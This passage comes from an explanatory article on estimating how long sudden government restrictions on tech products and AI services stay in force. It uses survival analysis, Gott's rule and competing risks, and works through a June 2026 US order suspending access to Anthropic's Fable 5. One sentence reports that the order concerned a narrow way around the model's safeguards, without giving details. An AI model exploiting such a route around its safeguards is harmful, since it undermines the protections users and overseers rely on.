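| 28 | 15 | 1 | 64.3% |
| 40 | 14 | 1 | 59.7% |
| 42 | 13 | 2 | 50.5% |
| 66 | 11 | 1 | 45.9% |
| 96 | 10 | 1 | 41.3% |
| 120 | 9 | 1 | 36.7% |
| 223 | 8 | 1 | 32.1% |
| 283 | 5 | 1 | 25.7% |
| 445 | 4 | 1 | 19.3% |
| 956 | 2 | 1 | 9.6% |

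About 64% of restrictions are still in force after 30 days, 46% after 90 days and 26% after 365 days. The median duration is 66 days. The mean would be much less useful because a few very long cases would dominate it.

The uncertainty is large, with 95% ranges of 44% to 84% at 30 days, 25% to 67% at 90 days and 6% to 45% at 365 days. These ranges come from a common formula, which appears in *Using Quadratic Programming to Reconstruct Data From Published Survival and Competing Risks*. It adds up d/(n(n − d)) over all the endings so far, where d is the number that ended and n the number under observation, then multiplies the square root of that sum by 1.96 and by the share in force. By day 30 the sum is 0.025 and its square root is 0.158, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.158 × 64%, or 20 percentage points.

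Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula treats every ending as independent and the endings of the three Grok blocks were not. The method also assumes that entries that drop out of observation are as likely to end soon as those that remain. Clark and colleagues warn that the standard methods are not valid when that assumption fails. It may fail for the Hua Hong letters. If Commerce withdrew them privately, the pool would wrongly show them as open.

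### Dropping the doubtful cases

The next table recalculates the curve under different choices about what to include.

| Version | 30 days | 90 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 entries | 64% | 46% | 26% |
| US entries only (10) | 89% | 44% | 33% |
| Foreign entries only (13) | 46% | 46% | 23% |
| The three Grok blocks merged into one of 12 days | 71% | 50% | 28% |
| Without five doubtful US entries | 56% | 39% | 22% |
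| Replaced orders counted as still in force | 64% | 55% | 35% |
| With the four very long foreign blocks | 70% | 54% | 38% |
| With the 2020 WeChat and TikTok bans as blocked on day 0 | 59% | 42% | 24% |

The five doubtful entries are the H20 requirement, which was eased but not lifted; the affiliates rule, which was suspended; the Hua Hong letters, whose dates are uncertain; the November 2026 chip rule, which is too new to judge; and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which applies only to government work.

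The 90-day figure is the steadiest, staying between 39% and 55%, and the US and foreign records have converged by then. The 30-day figure is much less reliable because those records are very different at that point. Foreign governments lifted seven of their 13 blocks within 30 days, whereas only one US entry, the June 2026 letter, ended that soon. A forecaster facing a new US order should therefore probably start above the combined figure of 64% for day 30, but below the US-only 89%, because that rests on only nine cases.

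### Updating as the days pass

The forecast for an order that has already lasted s days uses only past orders that lasted at least that long. If S(t) is the share of orders still in force on day t, an order that has reached day s has a chance of S(t)/S(s) of reaching day t. For example, 64.3% of orders were still in force on day 30 and 45.9% on day 90, so an order that has lasted 30 days has a 71% chance (45.9/64.3) of lasting 90. Doctors use the same calculation for patients who have already survived for some years, as *Conditional recurrence-free survival after curative esophagectomy* explains.

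A well-known alternative uses no past cases. In 1993, the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed that the chance of something lasting at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y), so anything has a 50% chance of at least doubling its age. According to Caves's first paper on the rule, Gott first had the idea at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when he gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2.7 to 24 years or so. The Wall came down 20 years later, within that range.

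For sudden restrictions the two methods disagree badly:

| Age now | Chance of reaching | From the pool | Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 30 days | 64% | 7% |
| 30 days | 90 days | 71% | 33% |
| 30 days | 365 days | 40% | 8% |
| 90 days | 365 days | 56% | 25% |

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) explains why the usual argument for Gott's rule doesn't apply to a particular thing whose age you know. The argument is that you are equally likely to observe something at any point in its life, so half of all the things you come across are in the first half of theirs. That is true in general, but once you know that something has reached age s, its chance of lasting to age t is S(t)/S(s), where S(t) is the share that survive to age t. This matches Gott's rule only if S(t) falls in exact proportion to 1/t, which would mean that the thing has no natural time scale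 of the kind that lifespan gives humans.

To test how much Gott believed the rule, Caves found six dogs older than ten and offered to bet him $1,000 on each, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

Sudden restrictions also have natural time scales. An agency needs at least a few days to hear from the company, check a fix and draft a withdrawal, which is why no restriction in the pool ended before day 4. Gott's rule, however, gives a two-day-old order a 50% chance of ending by day 4.

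But the pool is useless for very old restrictions. The curve is flat from day 956 to day 2,345 because only India's ban was left under observation. Taken literally, that would mean an order that reaches day 1,000 is certain to last another three and a half years. Gott's rule is more sensible here, and gives India's ban, now more than six years old, a 50% chance of lasting at least six more.

Neither method accounts for news, either. Caixin Global's *US Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025) reports that a call between Presidents Trump and Xi on 5 June 2025 produced a consensus on trade and export controls. On 27 June, when the software letters were 35 days old, China's commerce ministry published details of a framework under which the United States would cancel some restrictive measures. The pool, which includes the software letters themselves, gives an order of that age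 a 21% chance of ending within a week. A forecaster who had read the ministry's statement should have put the chance well above 50%, and the letters did end five days later.

### Two kinds of restriction

If every restriction had the same constant chance of ending each day, the 18 endings in 5,935 days of observation would imply a daily hazard of about 0.3%. That rate fits the data poorly, because it predicts that 91% of restrictions survive 30 days and only about 64% do.

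A better model assumes two groups. One consists of measures that the government will give up once it gets something, such as a trade concession or a new safeguard. The other consists of lasting policy. The simplest version, which statisticians call a mixture cure model, assumes that the second group never ends. Pakistan's block on X ended after 445 days, so it makes more sense here to give both groups a constant hazard and let the second be much lower. The best fit to the 23 entries is approximately:

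S(t) = 0.58 × e^(−t/35) + 0.42 × e^(−t/1060)

Restrictions fall into two groups, with 58% in a group where they last 35 days on average and 42% in a group where they last about three years.

| Share still in force after | Pool | One constant hazard | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 64% | 91% | 65% |
| 90 days | 46% | 76% | 43% |
| 365 days | 26% | 33% | 30% |

This does not prove that two groups exist. The paper on *survextrap*, a software package for extending survival curves, points out that a cure model produces exactly the same curve as a single population whose hazard falls towards zero. The problem is similar but milder here, because a single curve with a steadily falling hazard fits the 23 entries about as well as the two groups do.

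The two-group model is preferable because outsiders can sometimes tell on the first day which group an order belongs to. Before the ban on chip-design software ended, Trivium China (2025) noted that it would be disproportionately disruptive if it lasted, and thought it looked more like a negotiating tactic. Trivium was much less hopeful about the chip controls that President Biden had introduced. Forecasters can use such judgments to adjust the two-group model's weights of 58% and 42%, but can't include them in a single falling curve.

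The model also explains why the hazard falls. Many of the short measures end early, so an order that is still in force is more likely to belong to the lasting group, even though the order itself hasn't changed. That chance is 42% on the first day, 62% on day 30, 79% on day 60 and 90% on day 90.

The groups overlap. The controls on Nvidia's best chips look like lasting policy, and in 2023 BIS extended them to the weaker A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with them. But in December 2025, after three years of controls, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second-best chip, the H200, to China in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

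There is also little evidence on how accurately people forecast once they have assumed a type. In *World modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable* (2026), a developer at FutureSearch wrote that he knew of nobody who had measured the accuracy of conditional forecasts. He thought they were safest when the condition was already true or false, as with the motive for an order. If the condition is a future decision, he reasoned, the forecaster must also consider everything else that might lead to it.

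### How restrictions end

A forecaster often needs the chance of one particular ending. Counting only that ending and treating all the others as if observation had simply stopped is wrong, because a case that has ended one way can no longer end another. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) shows this with patients who die of something else before they can develop the disease under study.

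The correction takes two steps. The first is to calculate the share of restrictions that have not yet ended in any way, which is the ordinary survival curve. The second is to multiply the share just before each ending of the type in question by the fraction of restrictions under observation that ended that way, and add up the results. For example, just before a rule replaced TSMC's letter on day 66, 50.5% of restrictions were still in force and 11 were under observation. That ending therefore adds 50.5% ÷ 11, or 4.6 percentage points, to the total for replacement.

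| By day | Lifted, suspended or licensed | Replaced | Blocked by a court | Expired | Still in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| 90 | 45% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| 365 | 65% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 26% |

The simpler method would put the chance of lifting within a year at 69% instead of 65%. The error is small because only two orders were replaced, but it would grow if more were. Replacement rarely frees a company from the restriction, so the chance that a company still faces it after a year is the 26% chance that the order remains in force plus the 9% chance that it has been replaced, or 35%.

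Courts blocked none of the 23 restrictions in the pool, but the true rate could still be as high as about 13%. The pool leaves out the WeChat and TikTok bans that judges blocked in 2020, and adding them gives 2 in 25, or 8%. Tornado Cash counts as lifted rather than blocked because the sanctions stayed in place after users won on appeal. For a US order, estimates built from the steps of a lawsuit are better than the pool's rate. Those estimates are about 4% within 60 days for an is-informed letter and 14% for an order that courts can review more freely.

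No order in the pool expired, mainly because few of them had an end date. A 1% estimate for expiration is reasonable unless the order's text sets an end date. If it does, that date matters more than the curve, though governments can move their own deadlines, as the repeated extensions of the TikTok enforcement pause show.

### The June 2026 order, forecast on its second day

A fair test of the method uses only what was known on 13 June 2026. That removes the order itself and the November 2026 chip rule, leaving 21 entries. It also shortens four open entries: on that date, the Hua Hong letters were 59 days old, the Pentagon's designation 102 days, Italy's order against DeepSeek 499 days and India's ban 2,175 days.

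Step 1 is to take the base rate from the recalculated curve, which shows 67% of restrictions still in force after 30 days, 47% after 90 and 24% after 365. The median is again 66 days, and the chance of an end within 18 days is 5 in 21, or 24%. The order's having lasted one day doesn't change these estimates, because no earlier restriction had ended that quickly. Using only the eight US entries would have been a serious mistake, since none of them had ended before day 40 and the estimated chance of an end within 18 days would have been zero.

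*Step 2: the type of order.* Fitted to the 21 entries, the two-group model again puts 58% in the short group, which has an average duration of about 39 days, compared with about 930 for the long group. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the first evening, was the best public evidence of which group this order belonged to. The company had received the letter at 5:21 p.m. It gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood the concern to be about one narrow way around the model's safeguards. The company was complying, but it called the order a misunderstanding and was working to restore access to a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

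A specific technical complaint, a cooperative company and a large number of American users all suggest a short measure. But the government had published no conditions for lifting the order and was already fighting Anthropic in court, which suggests a lasting one. Suppose that, taken together, this evidence is twice as likely if the measure is short as if it is lasting. The odds of 58 to 42 then become 116 to 42, which raises the chance of a short measure from 58% to 73%. The factor of two is a judgement, and another forecaster could reasonably choose three or one and a half.

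In step 3, the new weights give a 28% chance that the order ends within 18 days, 40% within 30 days and 69% within 90 days. The median is 43 days.

The fourth step is to estimate how the letter might end. By day 90, a reasonable split is 55% that it has been lifted, 10% that a rule has replaced it, 4% that a court order has ended it, and 31% that it is still in force. Expiry gets less than 1%, since letters of this kind normally have no end date.

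Commerce lifted the order on day 18, so the forecast's median was more than twice the actual duration. This was not very surprising, since the forecast gave a 28% chance of the order ending by then. The forecast's 80% range ran from 6 days to about two and a half years, which reflects the uncertainty but is little help to a customer deciding whether to switch to another model. The 28% forecast that the order would end by 30 June has a Brier score of 0.52, worse than the 0.28 for Polymarket's 47% two days later.

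Better judgement about the type of order would not have helped much. A forecaster certain the order was a short measure would still have given only a 37% chance of it ending within 18 days. Gott's rule did better, giving a 94% chance of an end by day 18 when the order was one day old. But the rule gives that forecast for any one-day-old order, and only five of the 21 earlier restrictions ended within 18 days.

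Updating on elapsed time alone would have made the forecast worse. On 23 June, when the order was 11 days old, the model's probability that it would end by day 18 had fallen to 11%. By then President Trump had said that Anthropic was no longer a threat, and three days later Commerce exempted its first trusted partners. Caves argues that current information about something in progress is usually more useful than a careful prior. The curve is a good starting point for the first few days, but after that a forecaster should spend more time on the negotiations.

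Whether the order would survive in court requires a separate forecast. The 4% estimate for is-informed letters applies to the first 60 days. There was a 41% chance that the letter would still be in force after that. Of the cases where it was, perhaps 30% would reach a final ruling by the end of the year, 35% of those rulings would go against the government, and 60% of those defeats would take effect. That adds less than 3 percentage points to the 4%. There was therefore about a 94% chance that the letter would survive in court to the end of 2026 or end some other way first.

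FutureSearch was less confident that the order would survive, giving a 14% chance of a court defeat by the end of 2026 and 22% by mid-2027. Its figures are higher partly because they include rulings that only narrowed the order. A high chance of surviving in court doesn't mean the order was lawful. The 35% above is fairly high for a national security case because Commerce's legal theory was weak, but a challenge to an order that lasts 18 days seldom reaches a judgment.

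### Rules of thumb

The numbers in this table are for the start of a forecast, when there is little news. The numbers from the pool have wide ranges, and several of the others are judgements based on a handful of cases.

| Rule | Evidence | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A new order has a 64% chance of outlasting 30 days and a 46% chance of outlasting 90. | The 23 pooled restrictions | Nepal restored 26 platforms after 4 days. |
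| An order that reaches day 90 has a 56% chance of reaching a year. | The ten entries that got that far | The government relented on Nvidia's H20 on day 96. |
| A US export restriction that arises from a live trade dispute has a 65% chance of relief within 100 days. | All three episodes of 2025 ended in relief. | The Hua Hong letters came weeks before a summit and have no known end. |
| A restriction that closes a gap in chip controls has a 20% chance of relief within 100 days. | The 2022 and 2024 letters became rules. | The H20 requirement also closed a gap. |
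| If a foreign regulator publishes conditions and the company promises to meet them, access has a 70% chance of returning within 60 days. | ChatGPT in Italy, and the similar bargains over Grok | DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea and was away for 72 days. |
| A court has a 4% chance of blocking an is-informed letter within 60 days, and 14% for orders open to ordinary review. | Export controls' exemption from most judicial review, and the record of injunctions and stays | Judges stopped the WeChat and TikTok bans before they began. |
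| A disputed order has at least a 50% chance of revocation after the other party wins the presidency. | The mass revocations of January 2025 | Biden left in place the order to sell TikTok's US business. |
| After the government relents, allow one day for a developer to restore service and up to 25 for its distributors. | Fable 5 came back in a day, and app stores took 24 days to restore TikTok. | Most users still had no access to Mythos 5 after its controls ended. |

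The rules overlap, so a forecaster should use the most specific one that fits instead of multiplying several together. Sometimes two rules fit but give different estimates. The H20 requirement arose during a trade dispute and also closed a gap in chip controls, so one rule gives 65% and the other 20%. With no reason to favour either, the average of about 43% is a fair first estimate. The forecaster should then find out whether the other government is offering anything in return.
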